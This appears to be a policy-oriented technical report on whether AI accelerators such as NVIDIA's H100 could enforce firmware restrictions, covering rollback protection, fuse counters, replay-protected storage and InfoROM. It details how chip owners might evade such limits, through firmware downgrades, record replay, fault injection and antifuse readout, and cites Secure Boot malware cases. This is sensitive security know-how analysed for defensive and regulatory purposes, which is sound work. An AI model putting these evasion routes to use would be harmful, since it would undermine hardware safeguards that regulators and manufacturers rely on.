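Public documents don't appear to give the number of rollback fuses on the H100 or on Blackwell GPUs. The nearest evidence comes from GA102, an earlier Ampere-generation chip best known for gaming cards. In Debian's *ga102.rs*, a file from the Linux driver, each of three processors on the chip has 16 registers for firmware versions, and the driver takes the position of the highest set bit as the version. The code doesn't give the number of usable fuses behind each register.

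The same driver helps explain why some NVIDIA firmware files carry several signatures. A copy of the code at Radix Linux shows that the file lists a version for each signature and identifies a fuse register, which the driver uses to pick a signature that suits the chip. Letting the driver choose gives the owner no obvious way round the check, as long as the GPU makes its own comparison with the fuses.

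The H100 evidence doesn't show that rollback protection would keep firmware restrictions in place. The passage Petrie quotes from the H100 NVL product brief attributes rollback protection to the CEC device, the separate security chip on the board. That chip doesn't check the FMC or GSP-RM, so a minimum version enforced only there wouldn't stop an owner from loading an old GSP-RM.

NVIDIA may well enforce a minimum version for those files too, since it has used such checks on other chips for years. To put a restriction in GSP-RM, a regulator would still need NVIDIA to confirm which processor compares the version, where the minimum is stored, and how many times NVIDIA can raise it.

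### Flawed releases and chips that never update

Rollback protection does not block a flawed release at or above the minimum. In the example, releases 12 and 13 contain a bug that lets an owner skip the usage limit. Release 14 fixes it, but a chip with a minimum of 5 will still run all three. An owner who keeps a copy of release 13 can go back to it and skip the limit until the minimum reaches 6.

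Petrie warns that a single vulnerable release could be "exploited indefinitely" on chips last updated before it came out. Those chips will accept the vulnerable release as an upgrade. Petrie recommends testing each release thoroughly before deployment and, if someone finds a flaw anyway, telling owners to install a fix that also raises the minimum version the chip will accept.

Testing reduces the risk, but an owner needs only one serious bug in any release the manufacturer signs. Publishing firmware less often would help, as would putting the restriction in a small, separate piece of firmware with its own minimum version, so that a new memory feature couldn't introduce a bug into the code that enforces the restriction.

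Rollback protection also cannot force a chip to update. A chip with release 11 and a minimum of 4 can run release 11 for as long as the hardware lasts, even if NVIDIA has since published release 14. The minimum is stored in each chip, so publishing an update does not raise it on a machine that doesn't install the update. The manufacturer can set a higher minimum on new chips before they leave the factory, as Petrie suggests, but raising it on chips already sold requires the owner's cooperation.

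The manufacturer needs the owner's cooperation once to impose the original restriction. After the owner has installed release 12 and the chip has raised its minimum to 5, the owner cannot return to unrestricted firmware by ordinary means. But each later fix needs the owner's cooperation again, and an owner who has found a way to exploit release 12 has a strong reason to refuse. The version check alone cannot put pressure on the owner to cooperate, but proof that the chip has raised its minimum, or a licence that expires, could.

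### The Windows boot manager

PC makers and Microsoft have dealt with the same problem for years, on machines whose owners mostly want the protection. PCs use a version of verified boot called Secure Boot, in which the firmware keeps one list of certificates it trusts and another of certificates and files it must refuse. The first Microsoft program it checks is the Windows boot manager, which starts the rest of Windows.

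In 2022 Microsoft fixed Baton Drop, a flaw in the Windows boot manager that let attackers bypass Secure Boot. But it didn't revoke the certificate behind the old boot managers, according to UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows*. Malware called BlackLotus exploited this by replacing the current boot manager with an older, vulnerable one, as SafeBreach's *Windows Downdate* (2024) describes. The PC accepted it because its signature was genuine. In March 2023 the security firm ESET confirmed that BlackLotus worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines, according to TecnoAndroid's *BlackX, il bootkit UEFI che aggira Secure Boot con Baton Drop*.

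Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) describes the company's response, which has now lasted more than three years. In May 2023 Microsoft released protections that administrators had to turn on manually. It first tried to list the vulnerable boot managers individually. In April 2024 it abandoned that approach for one it considered more reliable, offering to block the 2011 certificate it had used to sign them all.

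Blocking the certificate also blocks good copies of the old boot manager, including those on recovery drives and installation disks. If a company revoked it too early, a broken PC might be unable to start from its recovery disk. Some PCs had faulty firmware that couldn't update the lists, and some VMware virtual machines failed to start afterwards. Reformatting the disk doesn't undo the change. Microsoft therefore advised administrators to test one device of each type before going further, and left the revocation off by default.

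Microsoft promised at least six months' notice before making the revocation automatic. As of late August 2026 it had not announced a date, so automatic revocation cannot begin before late February 2027 if the company keeps that promise.

Attackers are still using the gap. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (October 2026) describes new malware that uses the same flaw and resembles BlackLotus. The attackers targeted diplomatic organisations in Central Asia in early 2026. According to TecnoAndroid, the targeted machines all ran fully updated Windows, but their administrators hadn't turned on the revocation. Infobae's *Actualizar Windows no parece suficiente* (2026) reports that, in the case Kaspersky investigated, the company's own security software stopped the attack before the spying began.

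The 2011 certificate expired on 19 October 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot*. A file signed before that date is still accepted until someone puts it or its certificate on the forbidden list. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that PCs without the replacement certificates continue to start normally but can no longer receive new boot revocations. *Forgotten Microsoft-Signed Bootloaders Let Hackers Bypass Secure Boot For 11 Years* (Harper, 2026) describes outdated boot programs with Microsoft signatures that attackers could use against Secure Boot for more than a decade.

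In July 2024 Microsoft added a minimum version check to the boot manager, much like NVIDIA's ratchet. A new boot manager compares its own version number with one that the PC's firmware stores, and refuses to run if its own is lower. But each boot manager has to run this check on itself, and those from before the change don't contain it, so Microsoft also needs to block the old certificate.

A PC's owner can also undo the Windows revocation. Microsoft tells users whose PC won't boot to turn off Secure Boot and reset its keys to the factory defaults, which removes the revocation. This is reasonable for a PC, but on a restricted accelerator it would also let the owner return to unrestricted firmware. Keeping the minimum version in fuses prevents that, but it also rules out this way of recovering a device that won't start.

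NVIDIA would have some advantages over Microsoft, because it controls the firmware on its own chips and has far fewer models to test than there are types of PC. But it might not be able to raise the minimum firmware version everywhere within weeks of finding a bug. Many of Microsoft's customers still hadn't applied its fix three years later, even though they had good reason to want it.

### When a faulty update cannot be undone

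Data-centre operators often respond to a bad update by reinstalling the previous release. They can do this within hours, without waiting for the manufacturer to find the bug. Rollback protection removes that option when the previous release is below the new minimum.

Once customers install firmware 1.8.0 or later on HGX Hopper, NVIDIA's server platform that connects several Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA doesn't support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. It gives this warning in its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* to customers who use its Secure AI features, which protect data while the GPU processes it. NVIDIA doesn't explain there whether the hardware refuses the older firmware or the company just won't help customers who install it.

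The same page shows why an operator might want to return to older firmware. In one of the secure modes, firmware 1.6.0 could make a GPU "fall off the bus" during start-up, meaning the host computer loses contact with it. NVIDIA told customers to use 1.7.0 instead. If a similar fault appeared in 1.8.0, a customer using Secure AI would have to wait for a corrected release, turn off the affected feature, or leave the GPU idle.

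NVIDIA has a similar rule for ConnectX-8, a network card for data centres. According to NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*, the card doesn't support downgrades to versions earlier than 40.45.1020. A server can therefore contain several parts whose updates are hard to reverse, so an operator who needs a particular combination of versions has to test them together before installing any.

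The manufacturer can still undo a bad change by publishing the old code as a new release. It could take release 13, add the security fix from release 14 without the faulty feature, and sign the result as release 15 with security version 6, which the chip would accept. But only the manufacturer can do this, so the customer has to wait for it to build and test the release.

Operators would be safer if the manufacturer made installing a release and raising the minimum security version separate steps. They could run release 14 for a month, first on a few machines and then on all of them, before the minimum went from 5 to 6. If something broke during that month, they could return to release 13. An owner trying to evade the usage limit could also go back to release 13 during that month and exploit the bug, so a regulator would have to decide how much unauthorised computing it could tolerate to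 have fewer disabled accelerators.

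## How a chip stores a record its owner cannot change

A restricted accelerator has to keep several records when the power goes off, including the minimum firmware version, the hash of the manufacturer's public key, the chip's identification number, a secret it uses to prove its identity, a record of the permissions it has used, and its settings.

### Secrecy, write protection and freshness

These records need different kinds of protection. Secrecy means the owner cannot read a record, write protection means the owner cannot change it, and freshness means the owner cannot replace it with an earlier one.

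| Record | Example size | Secrecy | Write protection | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the public key | 384 bits | No | Yes | Not needed, because it never changes |
| Minimum firmware version | 128 bits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identity number | 128 bits | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Device secret | 512 bits | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Used permissions | Depends on the scheme | No | Yes | Yes |
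| Settings | A few bits each | Rarely | If the setting restricts the owner | If the setting restricts the owner |

Most of the sizes come from CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for an open root-of-trust design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped start. The size of the identity number comes from a fuse bank described in Microchip's *14.4.1 Holding Registers*.

A blown fuse provides both freshness and write protection, because nobody can restore it by normal means. But fuses still need a lock, since anyone who controls the programming circuit can blow the ones the factory left intact. Blowing more fuses in the key hash would probably just ruin the chip. About half of the hash's 384 bits are already 1, so an owner who wanted to substitute another public key would need one whose hash also had a 1 in all of those places, which is infeasible to find.

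A fuse that can switch off a protection is more dangerous. Caliptra has one that turns off rollback protection on development chips. Blowing it on a customer's chip would remove the protection permanently, so CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* forbids factories from blowing it on production devices.

### Device identity

A chip needs a secret as well as an identity number because anyone can copy a number. The secret, like the one in each H100's fuses, lets the chip prove that the number is its own. Petrie wants the owner to be able to read the number but not change it. The owner needs the number to request a licence for that chip, but an owner who could change it could give thousands of chips the same number and run them all on one licence.

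Caliptra can create its secret inside the chip. During manufacture, the boot ROM takes 512 bits from the chip's random number generator and writes them into fuses. At each cold start, the chip decrypts this value with a separate key and uses the result to derive its identity keys. Someone who read only the fuses would still need the decryption key.

### From fixed wiring to flash

The oldest way to store a permanent record is mask ROM, in which the factory builds the data into the physical pattern of the chip. The factory prints every chip of a design with the same masks, the stencils for each layer, so every copy holds the same data. That suits a boot ROM but not an identity number. Mask ROM also offers little secrecy. Video-game enthusiasts recover old games by stripping chips down to the layer that holds the data and photographing it, according to *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS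 Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025).

An electrically blown fuse is a thin conducting link. In one common type, the link is a strip of silicon coated with silicide, a compound of silicon and metal that conducts well. A large current pushes the silicide towards one end and leaves a gap in the coating. In one example that Zonenberg and colleagues cite, the link's resistance rose from 150 ohms to more than 3,000, a difference the chip can easily detect. The gap is also visible under an electron microscope after someone removes the layers above it.

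Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts as an insulator between two conductors. A pulse of roughly 6 to 10 volts ruptures the insulator and leaves a conducting path. Modern antifuses use the insulating layer of an ordinary transistor, so the factory needs no extra steps. That layer can be about a nanometre thick, which makes the rupture too small for a scanning electron microscope to show.

One-time memory is awkward to use. ZeroRISC's *Tidying Up* explains that blowing fuses takes so much charge that a chip has to do it one word at a time, and that a small fraction of fuses never blow. To erase a secret, the chip blows all the remaining fuses in the field that stores it.

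A physical unclonable function, or PUF, derives a key from accidental differences between chips. In one common type, the chip turns on a block of working memory and reads it before writing anything there. Tiny mismatches between transistors determine whether each cell starts as a 0 or a 1, and most cells start the same way every time. The chip corrects the rest with error-correction data, which it can keep in ordinary flash, and turns the result into a key. The key doesn't exist while the power is off. A PUF could replace the device secret but none of the other records, because it cannot store a chosen value or keep a count.

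Flash memory stores each bit as electric charge inside an insulating layer, and the chip can remove the charge and write again. Embedded flash is on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Two newer embedded memories are also rewritable. Magnetic memory (MRAM) stores a bit as a direction of magnetisation, and resistive memory (RRAM) stores it as the resistance of a thin film.

External flash is a separate chip that an owner can unsolder, read and rewrite. Putting it inside the processor's package doesn't help much, because the wires between the two chips are easy to find and, as Zonenberg and colleagues note, the equipment for reading the data is relatively cheap.

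| Technology | Rewritable? | Typical capacity | Fit with leading-edge chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | No | Kilobytes or more | Good | Same on every chip, and readable under a microscope |
| Electrically blown fuses | Each bit once | Hundreds to thousands of bits | Good | Few bits, and readable under an electron microscope |
| Antifuses | Each bit once | Up to tens of thousands of bits or more | Good | Cannot be reused, and secrecy is weaker than vendors claimed |
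| PUF | No | One or a few keys | Good | Noisy, and cannot store chosen data |
| Embedded flash | Yes | Kilobytes to megabytes | Poor below 28 nm | Extra manufacturing steps |
| MRAM and RRAM | Yes | Kilobytes to megabytes | Improving | MRAM is sensitive to magnets, and RRAM to extreme conditions |
| External flash | Yes | Megabytes or more | Separate chip | Owner can copy and restore it |

### Why accelerators have few rewritable secure bits

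At the 90-nanometre generation, embedded flash needed eleven more masks than ordinary logic. The factory has to carry out the extra steps on the whole wafer, even if each chip needs only a few hundred bytes of flash. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, says flash is also hard to combine with the materials in newer transistors, and harder still with the fin-shaped transistors that followed.

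According to TechInsights' *Renesas, TSMC Embed Fast MRAM*, embedded flash is unlikely to advance beyond 28 nanometres. Industry sources disagree about the reason. IEEE Circuits and Systems Society's *Overview of Embedded Nonvolatile Memories for Automotive and IoT Applications* attributes the limit to the structure of the floating-gate cell, one of the two main types, and describes the other type as potentially scalable. Semiconductor Digest reports a broad consensus that the barrier is economic. NVIDIA's H100 uses a TSMC process several generations past 28 nanometres, so its rewritable on-chip memory almost certainly loses its contents without power.

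MRAM is the most likely replacement, and TechInsights judges it to be further along than RRAM. But the IEEE overview lists problems with manufacturing yield and with keeping data at high temperatures. The second problem matters for an accelerator, which runs hot all day. Synopsys' *Flash Forward* adds that strong magnetic fields can disturb MRAM. *A Logic-Compatible 2-Transistor Embedded Bipolar RRAM MACRO* describes an RRAM design that needs no extra masks. That would remove much of the cost, but the researchers built it at 28 nanometres.

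A designer could instead store the record in ordinary working memory powered by a battery. Some high-security devices do this so that they can wipe the memory if they detect tampering. On an accelerator, however, a flat battery would also wipe the record, and the chip would then have to stop working until someone restored the record.

Most records on the chip itself therefore have to be stored in fuses. Petrie guesses that an existing accelerator might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses.

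### Binding outside memory to a counter

If a record changes often, the chip probably has to keep it in external flash, where the owner can replace it with an old copy. Signing or encrypting the record doesn't prevent this, because the old copy still has a valid signature and still decrypts correctly.

The remedy is to number every record and keep the current number on the chip, in a monotonic counter, which can only increase. The record in flash then has three parts:

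D, n, MAC(k, D, n)

D is the data, n is the record's number, and k is a secret key that only this chip has. A message authentication code (MAC) works like a signature but uses the same secret key to create and check it. At start-up, the chip recalculates the code and accepts the record only if the code is correct and n equals the counter C.

Suppose the chip counts computing time in blocks of 100 hours. When it is new, the flash holds record 0, which shows no hours used, and C is 0. To start the first block, the chip writes record 1, which shows 100 hours used, next to record 0. It then raises C to 1 and starts computing. After ten blocks, the flash holds record 10, which shows 1,000 hours used, and C is 10. If the owner restores record 0, its code is still correct, but the chip rejects it because its number doesn't match C. The owner cannot renumber the record as 10 because that would require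 a new code, and only the chip has k.

The chip must write the new record before it raises C, and raise C before it does the computing. If it raised C first and lost power before writing the new record, no record would match and an honest owner's accelerator would stop working. If it did the computing before deducting the hours, a dishonest owner could cut the power just before each deduction and never run out of hours. Deducting the hours in advance prevents this, although a power cut halfway through a block wastes the hours left in it.

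The chip also cannot treat empty flash as a sign that it is new, or the owner could erase the record and start again. It should create a first record only when C is 0. If C is not 0, it should not compute until it finds a matching record.

### Counting with fuses

A 32-bit binary field can hold any value up to 4,294,967,295. But counting in binary means changing some ones back to zeros, and a fuse can change only from 0 to 1. Going from 1 to 2, for example, changes 01 to 10. The chip could blow the second fuse but not restore the first, so the field would read 11, which is 3. Blowing the next three fuses one at a time, from right to left, would give 7, 15 and 31.

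Fuse counters, such as those in NVIDIA's vehicle chips, store a value as the number of blown fuses, so 32 fuses allow 32 increases. No other encoding could allow more, because each increase has to blow at least one fuse.

The CHIPS Alliance specification requires this method for minimum firmware versions. If power fails partway through a step, the number cannot drop, and the chip can finish the step when it next starts.

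Some fuses don't blow when they should, so designers add spares. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* recommends three fuses for most counter steps, and the chip counts the step if any of the three has blown. The usual error-correcting codes don't work here, because their check bits sometimes have to change from 1 to 0 as the count rises. With three fuses per step, a 32-bit field gives only ten steps.

That may be enough for a minimum firmware version, which might rise once or twice a year, but it is far too little for a running total of computing hours. With 100 spare fuses and no duplicates, a chip that saved its total every hour would run out of fuses in just over four days. A designer has to save less often, as in the 100-hour blocks, or put the counter in rewritable memory.

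### Counters in a separate chip

Phones have a similar problem, and many solve it in the storage chip. A replay-protected memory block, or RPMB, is a small area of storage that accepts only authenticated messages. The processor and the storage chip share a secret key, which the manufacturer can write to the storage chip only once. The storage chip also keeps a count of successful writes.

To save a record, the processor sends the data, the current write count, and an authentication code over both. If the code is valid and the count matches its own, the storage chip saves the data and adds one to the count. If the owner later resends the same message, the storage chip rejects it because its count is out of date. To read a record, the processor sends a random number, which the storage chip includes in its authenticated reply so that the owner cannot replay an earlier reply.

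In the eMMC standard for phone storage, the write count has 32 bits, and once it reaches its maximum, the block can never be written again. Reaching the maximum would take 136 years at one write per second, so the flash cells would probably wear out first.

In 2020 Western Digital disclosed that, despite this protocol, an attacker could change the state of a block without the processor detecting it, for example by making a successful write appear to have failed. The owner of a restricted accelerator might also replace the storage chip with a blank one. To prevent this, the accelerator should blow a fuse when it first pairs with a storage chip and never pair again, but it would then become unusable when the storage chip wore out.

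A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip in many PCs, offers counters that software can raise but not lower. Under the current standard, TPM 2.0, these counters are 64 bits long. If someone deletes a counter and creates another, the new one starts above the highest value that any earlier counter reached, so deletion doesn't reset the count.

The practical limit is how often the TPM can write to its own flash. The older TPM 1.2 standard required a counter to survive one increase every five seconds for seven years, or about 44 million increases. A TPM 2.0 chip can reject requests that arrive too quickly. It can also keep the latest count in working memory and save it to flash only occasionally. A counter saved this way skips ahead after a sudden loss of power so that it never repeats a value.

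With either device, the count travels across the circuit board, where the owner can intercept it. The accelerator must therefore authenticate every reply and check that it comes from the device the accelerator was paired with. Both checks depend on a key inside the accelerator, as does the authentication code on a record in external flash.

### Reading a secret from antifuses

Memory vendors have long advertised antifuses as a safe place for such keys, claiming that nobody could see which ones had blown. A public challenge tested that claim on Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a small processor that costs about a dollar. In August 2024, the company hid a secret in the chip's antifuse memory and offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve it. When nobody succeeded within a month, it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

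Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced the results in January 2025. The company paid the full $20,000 for each of the four successful entries, all of which required physical access to the chip. Three used faults, which are brief disturbances that make a chip malfunction. One of these made the chip misread its security settings at startup, even though the antifuses storing them were intact. A permanent record can therefore fail to protect a chip if the circuit that reads it is vulnerable.

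The fourth entry, by Zonenberg's team at the security firm IOActive, read the antifuses directly with an ion-beam microscope. The antifuses on this chip are in pairs, and the technique showed whether at least one of each pair had blown, but not which one or whether both had. If a designer had stored a key in one antifuse of each pair and left the other blank, the technique would recover the whole key.

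Users can hide a key from this version of the attack by storing the opposite bit in the other half of each pair, so that every pair looks the same. IOActive warns in *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) that a more elaborate version could probably separate the two halves, though it had not tried this.

In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released a new revision of the chip. According to the company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the revision fixed the other flaws from the contest but not this one, which is in the design of the memory array. The peer-reviewed paper *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes all the attacks.

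The result is about reading antifuses, not rewriting them. A public-key hash or a minimum firmware version is no less secure when the owner can read it. A device secret is at more risk, but reading it out destroys the chip. If every chip has a different secret, an owner who extracts one can impersonate the destroyed chip in messages to a regulator but cannot unlock any other. If the manufacturer used one secret for a whole product line, reading out one chip could expose them all. IOActive makes the same distinction and sees little additional risk for designs with a separate secret in each device.

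It is less clear how far the finding applies to AI accelerators. When it published, IOActive had tested only one antifuse design, made on a 40-nanometre process, though it expects similar techniques to work on others. NVIDIA hasn't disclosed which kind of one-time programmable memory the H100 uses.

### Settings in NVIDIA's InfoROM

NVIDIA GPUs store some changeable records in InfoROM, a non-volatile memory on the board. According to NVIDIA's *Data Persistence*, these records include whether error correction is on, lifetime totals of memory errors, and a list of faulty memory pages the GPU should no longer use. They normally last for the life of the board, or until the user changes them.

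InfoROM also holds settings that NVIDIA calls knobs. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each knob has an active value, which applies until the next restart, and a persistent value in InfoROM, which applies after that restart. Knobs control features such as confidential computing, the configuration of NVLink connections to other GPUs, and the sharing of one GPU among several virtual machines. Software can change them through the FSP, the GPU's security processor, without installing new firmware.

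NVIDIA designed at least some of these records for the owner to change. An administrator can switch error correction on or off and reset the lifetime error totals with a standard command, according to Arch Linux's *nvidia-smi* manual page. This matters if a regulator wants to store a restriction here, such as a limit on NVLink connections. A usage total with the same permissions, for example, would not work as a limit because the owner could reset it.

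The GPU driver's response to damaged data is also too lenient for enforcing a restriction. If InfoROM fails a health check, the driver ignores some of its contents, and the GPU may continue to use memory pages that it should have retired, according to Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?*. This is reasonable for keeping a customer's server running, but an owner could escape a restriction that worked this way by corrupting the memory that stores it.

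None of these documents explains whether the FSP authenticates what it reads from InfoROM, which knobs only NVIDIA can change, or whether the GPU would detect an old copy. A laboratory could test the last point by copying InfoROM, changing one harmless setting, restoring the copy and restarting the GPU. If the old setting came back without an error, NVIDIA would need to add a freshness check before storing a restriction there. A firmware update could add the check by tying InfoROM to a fuse counter, but only if the GPU has spare fuses and can still blow them after leaving the factory.

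## Why modern processors have these features and what they already restrict

Chip makers added verified boot, rollback protection and secure storage well before anyone proposed using them to restrict AI. Most buyers wanted protection from intruders. Some manufacturers also wanted control over how people used or resold their products.

### Intruders, cloud customers and thieves

In 2018 the security firm ESET found LoJax, malware that a Russian hacking group had hidden in the start-up firmware of PCs. Neither reinstalling Windows nor replacing the hard disk removed it. A PC that checked all its start-up firmware against a key in hardware would have refused to run the malware.

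Cloud companies face the same risk whenever a server passes from one customer to the next. In 2019 the security firm Eclypsium rented a server from IBM, changed a single bit in the firmware of its management controller, and returned it. When Eclypsium rented the same server again, the altered bit was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling the firmware between customers.

Some customers also want protection from the company that runs the server. The H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data and models secret from the operator while the GPU works on them. NVIDIA lists software rollback and replay among the attacks this feature should resist. Without rollback protection, an operator could load old, flawed firmware and use the flaw to read the data.

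This commercial use is the closest to a firmware restriction, because in both cases the adversary controls the machine. But NVIDIA doesn't encrypt the memory inside the GPU package, which it considers secure against "everyday physical attack tools". Someone trying to unlock thousands of accelerators could afford better tools.

NVIDIA has since extended the feature to whole racks. According to VentureBeat, its Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every link between 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so customers can check the hardware cryptographically instead of relying on a contract with the cloud provider.

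Phone makers use verified boot to deter thieves. In 2013 Apple added Activation Lock to the iPhone, which requires the owner's password before anyone can erase and reuse the phone. Over the next year, reported iPhone thefts fell by about 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, though other causes may have contributed. Verified boot stops a thief from replacing the software that enforces the lock. In 2019 a researcher published a boot ROM flaw in the iPhone X and several earlier models, and people soon used it to bypass the lock on those phones. Disabling smuggled accelerators would work in a similar way, and a flaw in their boot ROM would be just as hard to repair.

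### Protecting NVIDIA's firmware

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how NVIDIA added protections over four generations of data-centre GPUs. The V100 authenticated its firmware with AES, a cipher that uses the same secret key to create and check an authentication code. Anyone who extracted that key from a chip might have been able to forge firmware, a risk that public-key signatures avoid. On the T4, NVIDIA encrypted the firmware to make bugs harder for attackers to find. Ampere boards added an external microcontroller that could reject firmware NVIDIA had revoked, and Hopper added a root of trust on the GPU itself.

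The signature checks have also restricted ordinary owners. Since the GTX 900 series of 2014, NVIDIA's gaming GPUs have required NVIDIA-signed firmware for several functions, including changing the clock speed. The volunteers who write Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver, couldn't sign their own firmware, so many cards ran far below their normal speed with that driver. Owners of newer cards got normal speeds only after NVIDIA released firmware that Nouveau could use.

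In this case, signed firmware limited a GPU's clock speed for years, even though skilled programmers wanted to remove the limit. But they had little money at stake, and anyone who needed full speed could install NVIDIA's own driver for free.

### What NIST SP 800-193 asks for

In 2018 the US standards institute NIST set out what buyers should expect from firmware security in its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), which cover protection, detection and recovery. A device should check the signature on an update before installing it and block every other way of changing its firmware. It should also detect corrupted firmware before running it and be able to restore a good copy.

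The guidelines also recommend that an update mechanism be able to block an unauthorised return to an older version with a known weakness, and that software be able to change important settings only through interfaces the device controls.

These requirements resemble the three protections, but NIST wrote them to keep a computer working for its owner. They allow an administrator to authorise an older firmware version, since there may be good reasons to do so. On a restricted accelerator, the administrator may be the person trying to evade the restrictions. A device can therefore meet the guidelines and still let its owner go back to unrestricted firmware.

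Server makers can buy much of this protection as a separate chip and add it to a board without redesigning the processor, which helps explain why these features are common. Microchip's TS50x controllers, for example, keep the processor in reset until they have verified its firmware, according to Help Net Security's *Microchip expands Trust Shield with PQC-ready root of trust and secure boot* (2026). Microchip aligns them with SP 800-193 and sells them partly to companies that need to meet new European and US security requirements. However, an owner who can rewire the board may be able to release the processor from reset before its firmware is verified.

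### Caliptra

Caliptra is an open root-of-trust design that manufacturers can use for free in CPUs, GPUs and storage controllers. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced it through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. They did so partly to support confidential computing, which requires every chip that handles a customer's data to prove that it is trustworthy. The companies wanted chips from different manufacturers to do this in the same way.

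Outsiders can inspect Caliptra's circuits and firmware for errors, which they cannot do with the FSP in NVIDIA's GPUs. Anyone can contribute to Caliptra, but a committee of the four founding companies settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to the CHIPS Alliance. If each company has one vote, a regulator who wanted Caliptra to keep licence records would need to persuade three of the four.

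A firmware restriction on an accelerator would need more than Caliptra. Caliptra's main functions are device identity, measured boot and attestation, according to EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust*. It verifies its own firmware and enforces a minimum version, but the manufacturer has to connect Caliptra to the rest of the chip and decide what happens when other firmware fails a check. In a server security chip from Axiado, for example, Caliptra measures the firmware while a separate component handles updates and recovery.

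Newer versions also let a data centre's owner endorse the code its chips run, according to Microsoft. This gives a cloud company a say over its suppliers' firmware. Endorsement wouldn't let an owner run altered firmware that the manufacturer hadn't signed, but it could give the owner a formal way to reject an update that adds a restriction.

Large customers may be the strongest influence on adoption. After talking to engineers at Caliptra's launch, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in all the computing, networking and storage-controller chips they buy (*First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips*). Microsoft has since reported "broad adoption".

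There is less evidence that AI accelerators use Caliptra. In October 2026, PUFsecurity (2026), which sells components for Caliptra, named the server-management chip maker ASPEED as a user and mentioned several unnamed makers of memory and networking chips, but no AI accelerator. The CHIPS Alliance listed speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA for related sessions at an industry summit that month, which suggests these companies are still interested. But none of these sources identifies an accelerator on sale that contains Caliptra.

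### What public documents establish for each vendor

AMD's data-centre GPUs contain a security processor that validates and loads firmware for other parts of the chip, according to the documentation for AMD's Linux driver. This is good evidence that the GPUs use verified boot, but it doesn't show whether they enforce a minimum firmware version or have room for other protected records.

Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and has mostly rented them out instead of selling them. Its Titan security chip is the root of trust for the whole TPU v5p server, according to dotmagazine (2026). This leaves open whether a TPU moved to a server without Titan would reject altered firmware. Google has also begun using OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, in Chromebooks and planned to put it in its data centres in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and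 more tomorrow?*.

Chinese accelerators are the hardest to assess because little detailed information about their firmware security is available in English. The table marks a feature as unknown, rather than absent, where public evidence doesn't show whether the chip has it.

| Accelerator | Root of trust | Runs only signed firmware | Refuses old firmware | Spare secure storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
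| NVIDIA H100 | On the GPU, with a separate security chip on some boards | Yes, according to NVIDIA | Documented for the firmware ROM on the NVL card; unknown for files from the host | Unknown |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | On the GPU | Yes, according to NVIDIA | Unknown | Unknown |
| AMD Instinct | Security processor on the GPU | Documented in outline | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google TPU v5p | Titan chip for the server | Unknown for the TPU itself | Unknown | Unknown |
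| Huawei Ascend and other Chinese accelerators | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A regulator can reasonably assume that an AMD or NVIDIA accelerator checks signatures. Secure storage (the last column) is a bigger obstacle, because none of these vendors has published how much of it is available for a usage limit.

### Does the H100 have all three?

Petrie's argument that the H100 has all three protections relies on the rollback protection listed in NVIDIA's (2024) product brief for the H100 NVL plug-in card. Rollback protection implies secure memory to store the minimum firmware version, but that memory could be in the CEC, a separate security chip that, according to the brief, provides the rollback protection. The brief doesn't give the memory's size or mention any spare space.

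A usage counter in the CEC would help only if the GPU could update it securely. The CEC uses up to two addresses on I2C, a two-wire connection on the board, but NVIDIA describes no command for the GPU's firmware to store a record in the CEC. A designer would have to add such a command and authenticate every message.

The brief also covers only one version of the H100. In an earlier brief for the H100 PCIe card, NVIDIA (2022) lists secure boot with the CEC but doesn't mention rollback protection. The SXM5 module, which NVIDIA sells for larger servers, also has a security chip. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page lists a firmware file for that module's root of trust, with "cec1736" in its name. When the update fails, Dell tells customers to turn off Secure Boot on the server, install the file, and turn Secure Boot back on.

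The CEC therefore runs replaceable firmware, and NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2* release notes list a separate version number for the root-of-trust firmware on the GPU tray. If a restriction depended on the CEC, an owner could attack the CEC's firmware as well as the GPU's, so the CEC would need its own verified boot and minimum firmware version.

The secret in each H100's fuses is better evidence that the GPU itself has some secure storage. But the factory writes that secret once, so its presence doesn't show that firmware can set more fuses after the chip is sold. NVIDIA's claim to resist software rollback could mean either that the GPU refuses old firmware, or that it runs old firmware and reports the version so that the customer can stop using the GPU.

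Operators can often go back to an older driver on an H100, and each driver includes its own version of GSP-RM, the GPU's main management firmware. So either the GPU has no minimum version for GSP-RM or NVIDIA rarely raises it. A laboratory could learn more by trying successively older drivers on a fully updated GPU and recording which firmware the GPU rejects.

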